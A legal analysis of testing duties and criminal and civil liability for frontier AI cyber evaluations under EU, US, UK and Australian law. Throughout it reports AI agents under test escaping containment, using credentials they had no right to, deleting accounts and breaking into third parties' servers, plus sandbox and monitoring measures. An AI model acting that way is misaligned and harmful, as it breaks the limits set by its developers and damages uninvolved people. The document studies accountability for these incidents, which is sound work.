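Under Appendix 3.4 of the Code, evaluation teams must have adequate access to the model, including, as appropriate, the version with the fewest safety measures, such as a helpful-only version. The company's report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, must also compare the risk with safeguards in place against the risk from the fully elicited model. A signatory probably couldn't make that comparison honestly without weakening the safeguards in at least some tests. The words "as appropriate" give signatories some discretion, but probably not enough to avoid such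 tests altogether for a model with strong cyber skills.

The same appendix requires adequate staff, computing budgets and time, and gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate length for most risks and methods. Irregular usually has two or three days for its runs before a release. The comparison is not exact, because the 20 days also cover designing the evaluation and analysing the results. Still, a company that gives its testers only two or three days should have to explain why.

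Signatories must have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate the model in addition to their own teams, with two exceptions. The first covers a model that is similar to, or safer than, one that has already passed. Among other conditions, it must score no higher than the earlier model on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially raise the risk. A new model that advances the state of the art will seldom qualify. The second exception covers a company that searched early and could not find a suitable evaluator, for instance after a public call open for 20 business days. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

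"Independent" here means that the evaluator has no financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory and is free from its control in reaching conclusions. A firm that earned most of its income from one developer would probably not qualify as independent of that developer. A developer that hires a contractor to build a test has therefore not necessarily obtained an independent evaluation.

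The Code's reporting rules would not reliably expose a badly run test. Signatories must give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, along with any transcripts that materially inform the understanding of a risk. Anthropic's July review found incidents in about 1 of every 23,500 runs. At that rate, five random samples would include an incident in about 1 of every 4,700 evaluations. The Office can ask for more samples, but it would need a reason to do so.

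### Securing the test

The Code is much less thorough about protecting bystanders. When evaluators get greater access to a model, Appendix 3.4 requires the signatory to consider the "potential risks to model security" and take suitable precautions. Appendix 4.4 calls for sandboxes around models, such as virtual machines. Appendix 4.5 calls for intrusion detection on all networks and a security team to respond to alerts.

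Those measures would help, but the sandboxes are meant to stop a model from copying itself out of the company, and the commitment as a whole concerns unauthorised releases, unauthorised access and theft of the model. An agent can attack a stranger's server through an open connection without copying its own parameters. A signatory might therefore protect the model very well and still leave open the route that the agents used in Irregular's environments.

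A lawyer for the Commission could reply that the Code lists loss of control as a systemic risk and that signatories may proceed with development only if such risks are acceptable. A Commission official made a similar point after the incidents, telling Reuters that they showed the importance of developers "really putting in place the necessary monitoring activities", according to the Financial Express. The argument is persuasive for a test that could cause damage across the EU, but much weaker for a break-in at one small company, where the harm is real but probably not systemic.

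EU law therefore clearly requires developers to test, but only partly requires them to test safely. For a bystander, the duty to test safely should be the clearer one. When the Commission next revises the Code, it should explicitly require signatories to contain their evaluations and protect outsiders, particularly since the Code encourages them to test models with fewer safeguards.

### What a company that has not signed must show

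A company that does not sign the Code is still bound by Article 55. Article 55(2) requires it to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. It could, for example, present its own test plan, explain why the methods reflect the state of the art and document the results. It would not have to copy Appendix 3, but it would need to justify much weaker testing.

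Signing the Code makes it easier for a company to show compliance, but under the Code's own objectives, following it is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". Only a harmonised standard, a European technical standard written at the Commission's request, would give a company a legal presumption that it had complied, and only for the obligations that the standard covered. A signatory that followed every measure could still, in theory, be found in breach of Article 55. In practice, a company that followed the Code carefully would be in a far better position than one that had made up its own approach as it went along.

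### American states: plans, reports and audits

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure, and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the company assesses whether its models have dangerous capabilities and how it uses outsiders to assess them. When the company releases a new model, it must publish summaries of the assessments it carried out under the framework and their results. It must also report serious safety incidents to the state and send it summaries of its assessments of risks from internal use.

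SB 53 comes close to requiring safety tests but does not do so. A company's framework must describe a method of assessing capabilities, so the company has to assess them somehow. But the law does not require adversarial testing, set a standard for elicitation or call for an outside evaluator. A company could probably comply by describing an assessment that relied mainly on paper analysis and then carrying it out.

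New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows California's law in relying on published frameworks and incident reports rather than prescribed tests. Illinois' SB 315 adds the outside audits that Transformer described, which check only whether a company followed its own plan. An auditor can ask for proof that the company ran a cyber evaluation before every release only if the company committed to this in its plan.

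None of the three laws therefore mandates testing in the sense used here. They may still lead to more testing, since a company that must publish its methods will not want to look careless beside its competitors. But this pressure works best on companies that care about their reputation.

### Federal testing by agreement

The federal government has twice come close to requiring these tests. In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of very large models to tell the government about their training and share the results of relevant red-team tests. The order mainly required reporting, though people often remember it as requiring tests, and a developer with no test results had none to share. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

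The second occasion came in spring 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos. *LLMs on Lockdown* (Jordamøn, 2026) reports that the White House considered mandatory evaluation before release, and that the economic adviser Kevin Hassett compared the idea to the approval of new drugs. Instead, an executive order of 2 June led to a framework of cyber tests, which the government completed in early August. Developers can choose whether to take part, as *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains.

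An article in Lawfare, a legal publication, argues that the president probably can't force AI companies into a review system on his own authority. The obvious legal basis is the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct industry and gather information for national defence. But the article concludes that none of the law's powers neatly covers forcing a company to disclose a model. The 2023 order relied on the same law, but to require reports rather than access to models. A federal testing mandate would probably need an act of Congress.

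The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body within NIST, tests models by agreement with their developers, and a company that disliked the terms could leave. By May 2026, it had agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. But CAISI has no statutory power to delay or block a release, or to disclose what it finds, according to the trade blog Tech Jacks Solutions.

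The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary too. The Associated Press reported that Trump and six technology companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed up to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord morally binding, but no court can enforce it. Its main commitments are also closer to auditing than to testing.

### Britain and China

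Britain's AISI is one of the most capable government testers, but no law requires developers to let it test their models, so it relies on their consent. The chairs of the EU's Code, while praising AISI's recruitment, noted in passing that it "does not even have regulation to enforce".

China requires a form of testing. Its 2023 rules on generative AI make providers of certain public-facing services carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. The accompanying technical standard has providers test their models' answers to a bank of questions, largely to find prohibited or harmful content. A developer may have to show that its chatbot avoids forbidden subjects without having to test whether the model can break into a network. The rules do not apply to research that a company has not offered to the public.

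The table separates the four kinds of duty. It covers only rules aimed at AI developers and leaves out general laws on privacy, computer security and consumer protection.

| Jurisdiction | Run a test | Publish | Report to the state | Be audited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Yes, for models with systemic risk | Summary of training content; under the Code, also safety summaries where needed | Serious incidents; under the Code, also a report on each model | No general audit; the Code usually requires outside evaluators |
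| California (SB 53) | No | Safety framework and assessment summaries | Safety incidents and summaries of internal-use risk | No |
| New York (RAISE, from 2027) | No | Safety framework | Safety incidents | No |
| Illinois (SB 315) | No | Safety plan | Safety incidents | Yes, from January 2028 |
| US federal government | No, only by agreement | No | No | Only under the voluntary accord |
| United Kingdom | No, only by agreement | No | No | No |
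| China | Yes, mainly of content in public services | Basic details of the service | Security assessment and algorithm filing | Regulators may inspect |

### A worked example

Suppose a company in California has trained a model using 5 × 10^25 operations and wants to sell it in France. Its engineers propose a cyber evaluation in which the model has its refusals removed and is connected to the live internet. When the security team objects, the engineers reply that EU law requires the test.

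The EU AI Act requires the company to evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing. The model was trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, so the Act presumes that it poses systemic risk. The Act's preamble lists offensive cyber capabilities among the risks to consider, so the company would find it difficult to justify leaving them out of its tests. But Article 55 does not require the company to remove the model's refusals or connect the agent to the internet.

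If the company has signed the Code, the engineers also have a good case for removing the refusals. Cyber offence is one of the four risks the Code specifies, and the evaluation must match what a capable attacker could do, which may include bypassing the refusals. A company that has not signed could try to justify another method to the Commission.

The Code does not seem to require the internet connection, because it accepts simulations. Its glossary suggests that testers can support the realism of an evaluation by documenting how the test environment differs from the real world, which would make little sense if every evaluation had to take place in the real world. The engineers could fairly argue that the agent needs realistic tools, since real attackers are online and the Code mentions tools as part of elicitation. But the company could copy the websites the agent needs into a closed network,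 or allow downloads from a short list of addresses, and record what the test therefore could not measure.

So the text requires a serious evaluation, the Code strongly favours reduced safeguards, and the company chooses whether to connect the agent to the live internet. Testers made different choices in 2026. AISI intended its agents to have internet access, as the newsletter *Look at Them, Dancing* notes, while OpenAI and Anthropic did not intend theirs to have it. A developer whose agent attacks a bystander through an open connection can't credibly blame EU rules for it.

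### When a promise to test becomes enforceable

A company may have promised to run a test that no law requires. Twenty companies have joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which began at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and twelve had published safety policies by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). A common element of these policies is an intention to run evaluations that do not underestimate a model's abilities. A published promise is not itself a law, but it can become enforceable in several ways.

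The clearest example is California's SB 53, which requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes and lets the state's attorney general seek a penalty if it does not. Suppose a company commits in its framework to running a cyber evaluation with a helpful-only model before every major release. If it skips the evaluation to meet a launch date, it breaks the law, although no California law would otherwise require the evaluation. The company can change its framework, but it must publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days.

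This gives the EU's Code some indirect force in California. METR (2025) has drafted an example framework, based mainly on the Code and secondarily on SB 53, that includes trigger points for evaluations and state-of-the-art elicitation. If a company adopted that text as its Californian framework, a voluntary European standard would become a commitment that an American official could enforce. The company's lawyers might respond by making the framework vaguer, which is the main weakness of a law built on companies' own promises. A promise to test "where appropriate" is far harder to enforce than one to test before every release.

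Consumer protection law can also hold developers to what they say about testing. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company whose statements mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. If a developer advertised that outsiders had tested a model and nobody had, the case would be fairly simple. A general statement that the developer aims to be safe would rarely be enough to support a case. The FTC has already received a complaint about OpenAI from the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a digital rights group, as the regulatory news service MLex reported in 2024. At the time, American companies were still reporting progress on the voluntary testing commitments they had made to the Biden administration.

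State officials have similar powers. More than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face incident, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). The request is evidence that regulators can get involved even when no law requires testing, though it is not an accusation. A developer can also commit itself to testing by contract. For instance, if it promises a business customer that it will test each new version and then doesn't, the customer could sue.

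None of this gives a bystander much direct help. Only the attorney general can bring a case for penalties under SB 53, a consumer protection case requires that the company misled consumers, and a contract usually protects only the parties who signed it. The promise also has to cover how the test is run. A company that promised only to test its model has kept that promise even if it ran the test in an environment with an open connection.

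## Is it a crime when an agent under test breaks into a computer?

It is probably not a crime unless a person meant it to happen. A person who did to Hugging Face what OpenAI's agents did would very likely have committed a federal crime in the United States. But an AI model is neither a person nor an organisation in law, so it can't be prosecuted, and the CFAA punishes access to a computer only when it is intentional. A prosecutor would have to show that someone at the company that ran the test intended the access. That would be difficult on the facts known so far, and British and Australian law raise much the same problem.

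### What the CFAA requires

The CFAA is section 1030 of Title 18 of the United States Code, and GovInfo publishes the official text as *Fraud and related activity in connection with computers*. Three of the Act's offences most closely fit what happens when a test goes wrong.

| Offence | Conduct | Mental state for access | Mental state for damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a)(2) | Accessing a computer without authorisation, or beyond it, and obtaining information | Intention | No damage needed |
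| (a)(5)(A) | Transmitting code or commands that damage a protected computer without authorisation | No access needed, but the person must knowingly cause the transmission | Intention |
| (a)(5)(B) | Accessing a protected computer without authorisation and damaging it as a result | Intention | Recklessness |

Access is usually easy to prove, since an agent that logs in to a server and copies files has accessed it. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybercrime* describes the CFAA as protecting computers with a federal interest, such as those of the government and banks. The definition of a protected computer also includes computers used in interstate or foreign commerce, so in practice it covers almost any computer that is online. Damage means harm to the integrity or availability of data or systems. Deleting a user account, as Claude Opus 4.7 did, would count, but copying files normally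 would not.

Only whoever controls a computer can authorise access to it, so neither a developer nor an outside tester can consent on behalf of a bystander, whatever they have agreed with each other. Finding a password on the public web does not give anyone permission to use it. But reading a web page that is open to everybody usually needs no special permission, so an agent that strays onto the internet does not commit the physical part of a crime at every step.

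The package that Mythos 5 uploaded to PyPI is a harder case. The owners of the 15 affected systems apparently installed new packages to inspect them, so a defence lawyer could argue that they had agreed to run unknown code. But they had not agreed to let the package's author take credentials and use them to enter a database.

Most of the legal argument concerns the mental state. A person is reckless if he consciously disregards a serious risk, but (a)(5)(B) covers a reckless test only if the access was intentional. Suppose a man deliberately enters a hospital's network to look around, runs a clumsy script and crashes a server. He is guilty under (a)(5)(B) because he ignored an obvious risk, even though he did not want to crash anything. Now suppose a researcher releases a program in what she believes is a closed laboratory, ignores signs that the network is open, and crashes the same server.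 She may have been just as reckless about the damage, but (a)(5)(B) does not cover her because she never intentionally accessed the hospital's computer.

The next offence in the list, (a)(5)(C), supports this reading. It covers access that causes damage and loss even if the intruder was not reckless about the damage, but the access must still be intentional. Congress therefore relaxed the mental state required for damage twice without relaxing the one required for access. In 1986 it had also replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in (a)(2), partly because senators worried about people who open somebody else's files by accident. According to the Senate committee's report, access had to be the person's "conscious objective".

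### Escaping a closed environment and using an open one

In the Hugging Face case, the agents' actions meet the conduct requirement of (a)(2). They entered another company's servers with credentials they had no permission to use, and copied private repositories. But OpenAI's staff meant the agents to attack the targets in ExploitGym and gave them no direct internet connection, which a company would be unlikely to do if it wanted its agents to get into Hugging Face. The disabled classifiers and the alerts in June are evidence that OpenAI was careless, perhaps even reckless, but not that it wanted the agents to reach Hugging Face.

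The decision to let the June run continue looks worse, but the staff who made it had seen agents moving around OpenAI's own research network, where OpenAI could consent to the access. If an engineer had instead watched an agent inside Hugging Face's servers and let it carry on, OpenAI would have known whose computer it was, and a prosecutor could argue that from that moment it intended the access to continue. OpenAI says it noticed nothing suspicious on its side until the attack was over.

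In the Irregular cases, the testers thought they were aiming at a simulation. An honest mistake of that kind, even a foolish one, generally rules out the required intention. The cases seem more promising for a prosecutor at first because people did instruct an agent to attack a named company, and a real company's domain matched the name.

The programmer mortoray (2026) replies in *Why aren't AI companies being charged for hacking?* that intention transfers, so someone who tries to hack one system and ends up in another still intended to hack. That reasoning fits a criminal who mistypes his victim's address, but not this case, because attacking your own simulated server is lawful and there was no criminal intention to transfer. Mortoray also argues that developers show intent through their choice of training data, tools and internet access. Those choices may explain why an agent is good at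 breaking into computers and inclined to do so, but they don't show that anybody wanted it to break into this particular computer.

The more natural charge for the package on PyPI is (a)(5)(A), which does not require access. A prosecutor would still have to prove that somebody at Anthropic knowingly caused the transmission and intended the damage, but Anthropic's staff did not know that the model could reach PyPI.

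A tester that connects its agents to the internet on purpose has less excuse. The UK's AISI did so, and its tests led to 19 attacks on uninvolved people and organisations, according to Hindustan Times' *Should AI labs be treated like the owners of dangerous animals?*. Under the CFAA, though, deciding to connect an agent is not the same as deciding to enter every computer it later attacks.

### Can prosecutors find the intention in the company?

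Rune Kvist, whose company insures AI firms, told the Hindustan Times that there can be no crime if no human intended to hack anyone, and called this "unacceptable". He is roughly right about the CFAA, but lawyers have suggested several ways around the problem.

At a Senate hearing in September, Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm proposed, as a thought experiment, replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the Hugging Face attack. He said the result would read like "a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*).

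The substitution matters because of how American law treats corporate crime. Since a 1909 Supreme Court decision about a railway, a company can be guilty of a crime that an employee commits in the course of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit, even if its managers didn't know. If a team of OpenAI employees had spent two days inside Hugging Face looking for the answers to a benchmark, the company could have been guilty even if it had told them not to.

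But that rule attributes a human being's guilty mind to the company. The CFAA applies to persons, which PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §1030* summarises as individuals and organisations, and an AI agent is neither. Nor is it an agent in the legal sense, since American agency law has treated computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. A criminal who sends an AI agent to steal from a bank's database therefore cannot blame the agent, but a developer whose agent acts against the developer's wishes has a much better defence. Ohm's comparison makes a strong case for changing the law, but under current law whether there was a crime depends on the word he replaces.

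Elimu Kajunju, a technology lawyer at the firm Rimon Law, told Johnson that only the first company could claim not to know what its agents might do, and that after "a second or third or fourth" case nobody can. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, OpenAI told California's attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though these were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that OpenAI responded to the state's lawsuit by pointing out that every major AI lab has identified the same problem. That may be a fair complaint about being singled out, but it would make it harder to claim ignorance the next time.

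However, repetition proves only that a company knew of a risk, and Congress required intent. A builder who puts up enough towers knows that somebody will probably get hurt, but he does not intend the injury. Anthropic also could not have learned from its first incident in time to prevent the others. Its models got out through the same open connection in January and again months later, but it found none of the incidents until it searched its records after OpenAI's disclosure in July. Kajunju's argument would be much stronger against a company that saw an agent attack a stranger, changed nothing and ran the same scenario again. A jury could reasonably infer that such a company meant the second attack to happen, or at least cared so little about preventing it that its denial was not believable.

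California's computer crime law suits Kajunju's argument better than the CFAA does, because it covers anyone who knowingly and without permission "causes to be accessed" a computer. But a prosecutor would still have to show that the company knew about the access, not just the risk of it.

Wilful blindness could fill part of that gap. American courts treat a person as knowing a fact if they believed it was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. A manager who heard that an agent might be online, and ordered staff not to read the logs until after the launch, would probably meet that test. Failing to check a connection that everyone assumed was closed would not. OpenAI's responders investigated the alerts in early July, which is more or less the opposite of avoiding the facts, although they did not do enough.

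Prosecutors have also sometimes combined what different employees knew to show what a company knew. At OpenAI, one team had noticed forbidden connections in May, and another let the June run continue. But wilful blindness and combined knowledge are substitutes for knowledge, and the access element requires intention. Courts have been much less willing to find that a company had an intention by combining the thoughts of several innocent people.

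Some practitioners rely on recklessness instead. Lawyers writing on Mondaq in the summer argued that a company might be liable under (a)(5)(B) if it told a highly capable model to exploit software flaws, deliberately switched off its safeguards and left it with even restricted internet access. A jury could well find such a test reckless. But the offence requires intentional access and reckless damage, and the lawyers apply recklessness to the access rather than the damage.

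Their precedents do not close the gap, because in both cases someone intended the access but not the harm, whereas a developer whose agent escapes can deny intending either. Robert Morris released a self-copying program in 1988 that spread through university, government and military computers. He had not meant to cause the damage, but he had designed the program to enter computers that he had no permission to use in that way, and an appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars*, a civil case from 2021, Porsche had deliberately sent its customers' cars a remote update, which caused unintended damage to a vehicle's system.

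A prosecutor could still argue that a developer intentionally sets its agent to access computers and is reckless only about whose they are. But the Justice Department's manual, which Johnson quotes, requires prosecutors to be prepared to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. The manual does not bind judges, so a court could in theory take a broader view, although courts usually resolve real doubt about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour.

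The same lawyers advise companies to document each decision to reduce safeguards, with the risk assessment and the names of those who approved it. This is sensible because a careful analysis can rebut a claim of recklessness. But if a company accurately describes the danger in a memo and then approves the test with no extra containment, the memo would support that claim.

Leonard Bailey, who used to head the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, reaches the opposite conclusion from the practitioners. "I would not be looking at a CFAA charge as the statute exists today," he told Johnson. His reading fits the statute's text better than theirs. He also doubts that an amendment would solve the problem, because laws of this kind are supposed to be neutral between technologies. This is a real difficulty, because if Congress made reckless access a crime for everyone, the offence could also cover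 a student whose badly written web crawler got into a private server.

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, has not changed this, because a president can't remove an element of a crime by executive order. The order directs the attorney general to prioritise CFAA cases against people who use AI to access or damage computers illegally, which may make prosecutors keener to bring such cases.

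### The exception for good-faith research

In 2022 the US Department of Justice announced that federal prosecutors should not charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) for good-faith security research, even when the elements of the crime are present. Prosecutors must consult the department's computer crime section before bringing any CFAA charge, according to iTnews' *'White hat' hackers no longer risk prosecution by the US*.

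The definition, which Legal News reprints, has three parts. The researcher must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw in good faith. The work must be designed to avoid harm to individuals and the public. The researcher must use the results primarily to make that class of device or service, or its users, safer. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ's Revised Prosecutorial Guidelines* (2022) adds that the evidence must show both that the conduct was research of this kind and that the defendant intended it to be.

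A developer does not need the exception for attacks on its own test environment, because it has authorised them. For an attack on a bystander, the developer would find each part of the definition hard to meet. OpenAI was measuring what its models could do, not looking for flaws in Hugging Face's servers on behalf of Hugging Face's users, and the agents were looking for help with their tasks. The isolation OpenAI built supports a claim that it tried to avoid harm, but the reduced safeguards and the early warnings weaken that claim. Reporting the Artifactory flaw to JFrog was in the spirit of the policy, though the flaw was in a different product from the servers that the agents attacked.

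The requirement of intention is awkward too. A developer's best defence to a CFAA charge is that it never meant its agent to enter the bystander's computer, but then it can't easily claim that it meant the entry as security research. A firm that deliberately sent an agent to look for flaws in strangers' servers would have a better claim to the exception, provided it took real care to avoid harm, even though most bystanders would probably prefer an accidental entry. The policy was evidently written for human researchers who choose their targets.

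It also gives no protection from state prosecutors or civil claims, and the department can change it without going to Congress.

### American investigations so far

No prosecutor had publicly charged a developer or an outside tester over these incidents by mid-November 2026. American authorities have used civil and consumer law instead. Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test* that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in July to find out whether its safety controls had breached the state's consumer protection laws. Fifteen states then demanded answers from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

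California went further on 16 November and sued OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance. The suit claims that OpenAI "knowingly" developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards, according to the Associated Press report in Broadband Breakfast, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). This is close to Kajunju's argument, but California does not have to prove an intention to access anyone's computer. The claims remain allegations. A private lawsuit also seeks to hold OpenAI responsible for its agents' conduct, and OpenAI calls it meritless, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*.

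### Britain and Australia

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 leads to a similar result in a slightly different way. Under section 1, a person commits an offence by causing a computer to perform a function with intent to gain access to a program or data, if the access is unauthorised and he knows that it is. He need not have any particular computer in mind, so a hacker has no defence that he attacked machines at random. But a tester who believes that every target belongs to the test has a defence, because he does not know that the access is unauthorised.

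Under section 3, which covers impairing a computer, recklessness about the impairment is enough. The section also treats causing an act as doing it, which makes it easier to hold the person behind a piece of software liable. But that person must know that the act is unauthorised. As in (a)(5)(B), recklessness about the harm does not replace the mental state required for the intrusion. AISI's staff meant the agents in its tests to be online, but a prosecutor would still need to show that the staff knew the agents were attacking systems without permission, not just that they might.

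Australia has had to consider the question after a separate incident. In June, an OpenAI agent was researching health statistics on four government websites during what OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) calls "internal training and evaluation". The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the agent had used three of the sites much as a member of the public might. The fourth was a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The agent asked for information there, did not get it and "effectively hacked into" the site, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australia’s Medicare Portal, Government Launches Probe* (2026). The agent read non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. The government found no sign that it had reached personal information.

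The task was harmless this time, so OpenAI had even less reason to expect an intrusion than in a hacking test. Qubit's *Ausztrália AI-hatóságot állít fel* (2026) reports that the broadcaster ABC concluded the company had probably not committed a crime under current Australian law. That is plausible, because the basic federal offence of unauthorised access to restricted data requires a person to intend the access and to know that it is unauthorised. Causation would be easier to establish, since conduct that substantially contributes to the access is enough.

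Australian law gives prosecutors one argument that American law does not. Under the federal Criminal Code, they can attribute intention or knowledge to a company by proving that its corporate culture encouraged or tolerated the offence. California's attorney general has blamed the Hugging Face attack on OpenAI's "internal culture", and a similar claim could matter in an Australian criminal court. Such a case would still be ambitious, since tolerating poor security is not obviously the same as tolerating unauthorised access.

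HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the Australian Federal Police told a parliamentary inquiry they had started no investigation or prosecution because they had received no formal report of a crime. The lack of an investigation therefore does not mean the police decided that OpenAI was innocent. The law firm Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access* notes that serious incidents can be referred to law enforcement. The government called the break-in "completely unacceptable", so it might have been expected to report it, if only to find out whether it was a crime.

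The government chose to look at the law instead. On 10 November it accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, and officials will now consider a "failure to prevent" offence. As Qubit describes it, a company would commit a crime if a model it developed caused harm and it had not taken every reasonable step to prevent that harm. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said that nobody should be able to argue that they "did not know the computer was loaded". Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) describes only "options" for an offence, and The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* quotes the prime minister as promising "consideration" of criminal law reform, though some coverage has treated the offence as settled. David Shoebridge, a Greens politician, complained that the government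 only ever considers its toughest measures.

Britain's offence of failing to prevent bribery, a well-known model, applies when someone connected with a company pays a bribe, so there is a guilty person whom the company should have stopped. When an AI agent breaks into a computer against its developer's wishes, there may be no such person. An Australian offence would therefore have to apply to the intrusion or the harm itself, or it would not cover the cases that prompted it.

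## Who pays the owners of the systems that were harmed?

So far, the owners seem to have borne most of the cost themselves. As of mid-November 2026, none appears to have sued a developer or an outside tester for damages. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*, reports that Anthropic regards liability for autonomous AI as an open legal question. In the United States, an owner's best claim is probably negligence. The owner would have a fair chance of showing that the testers were careless, but could still lose because American courts are reluctant to compensate purely financial harm.

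### Negligence

To win, a bystander must prove that the tester owed it a duty of care and breached that duty, that the breach caused harm, and that the law compensates that kind of harm. These rules come mostly from state law. California's rules matter most because OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters there.

Duty is the easier part to establish, at least where a test damages property. Anyone who creates a risk generally owes reasonable care to the people it might foreseeably injure, including strangers. A plaintiff need only show that the general kind of harm was foreseeable, though OpenAI could argue that it could not foresee an attack through a flaw in Artifactory that nobody knew about. By early July, however, OpenAI knew that its agents had already taken control of that product once. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and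 Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. A jury could treat such a failure as evidence of carelessness, but not as conclusive proof.

Since January 2026, section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code has also barred a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", as Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains. This helps a plaintiff who already has a claim but does not create one. The defendant may still dispute causation and foreseeability, or blame somebody else.

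Breach is harder to judge in a field with few settled practices. The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?*, points out that a plaintiff would first have to establish what counts as reasonable care in training, evaluating and containing a frontier model. Common practice is only a partial guide. In a 1932 case about tugs that lost their barges in a storm, the American judge Learned Hand held that the tugs should have carried working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most tug owners did not supply them. So OpenAI's point that every major AI lab has met the same problem would not be much of a defence.

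### What care would have cost

In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a formula. A barge had broken loose in New York harbour while the man in charge of it was ashore, and the court had to decide whether its owner should have kept him on board. Hand reasoned that an owner must take a precaution if the burden of taking it (B) is less than the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the loss the accident would cause (L), or B < P × L. American courts don't apply the formula mechanically, but it is useful for testing a claim of carelessness.

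Anthropic's July review found six affected runs among 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. At that rate, 10,000 runs would average about 0.43 affected runs. If the runs were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 35 per cent. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each affected run costs its victims $2 million. The expected loss from 10,000 runs is about $850,000. A precaution that would prevent every intrusion is worth taking if it costs less than that, and one that would prevent half of them is worth up to about $425,000.

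The runs are not independent, since four of the six affected runs repeated the same faulty scenario. If affected runs always came in groups of four, the chance that a batch of 10,000 contained any would fall to about 10 per cent, but a bad batch would contain at least four. The average would still be 0.43 affected runs per batch, but the expected loss would probably be lower, because four attacks on one company would probably cost less than attacks on four companies. A more serious problem is that the rate comes from one collection of tests. It should be much lower for a tester whose environments are properly closed, and could be far higher for one that repeats a faulty scenario thousands of times.

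The loss is uncertain too. If 99 incidents in 100 cost $2 million and the other cost $200 million, the average would be about $4 million, double the expected loss if every incident cost $2 million. A tester learns very little about that rare case from a few hundred harmless runs.

For the Irregular cases, the uncertainty hardly matters. Even with an assumed loss of only $20,000, the expected loss from 10,000 runs would be about $8,500, enough to pay an engineer for several days. Checking whether a supposedly closed machine can reach the internet should take less time than that. The check would not make the test less informative, since Anthropic's prompts told the model that it had no connection.

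The strength of OpenAI's defense depends on which precaution the plaintiff says it should have taken. Weil thinks Hugging Face's strongest argument would be that OpenAI acted unreasonably in relaxing the models' safeguards, but he doubts it would succeed, given the benefits of testing a less constrained model. He wrote this within days of OpenAI's first disclosure, before the company's August report described the warnings of May and June. A plaintiff would now do better to challenge the decision to restart cyber evaluations on 7 July with Artifactory still in place. Waiting for a safer way to supply software packages would have delayed the tests, which might have been a considerable burden for OpenAI. But agents had already taken control of Artifactory once, so the probability of another escape was much higher than 1 in 23,500.

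### Causation, loss and evidence

Causation should be fairly easy to prove in the Irregular cases. Anthropic believes that isolating the tests from the internet would have prevented the intrusions, and a plaintiff would quote this. The defendants could reply that the victims left passwords exposed or defended their websites poorly. In California, a victim's carelessness would usually reduce the damages in proportion to their share of the fault rather than defeat the claim.

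The main legal obstacle is that American courts generally refuse to compensate purely economic loss in negligence, meaning financial loss that does not follow from injury to the plaintiff's person or property. The rule prevents a single accident from making the defendant liable to an almost unlimited number of people. In 2019, for example, California's Supreme Court rejected claims by businesses that had lost customers when a huge gas leak drove residents out of the area.

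A company whose own servers an agent has entered has a stronger claim than those businesses, because the harm happened on its property. If the agent deleted files or crashed a machine, the company can argue property damage. If the agent only copied data, the company's main loss may be the cost of investigating, changing passwords and reassuring customers, which a court could well classify as purely economic. American courts disagree about how to treat data when making this distinction. A customer who lost sales because Hugging Face was busy with the clean-up would have a much weaker claim than Hugging Face.

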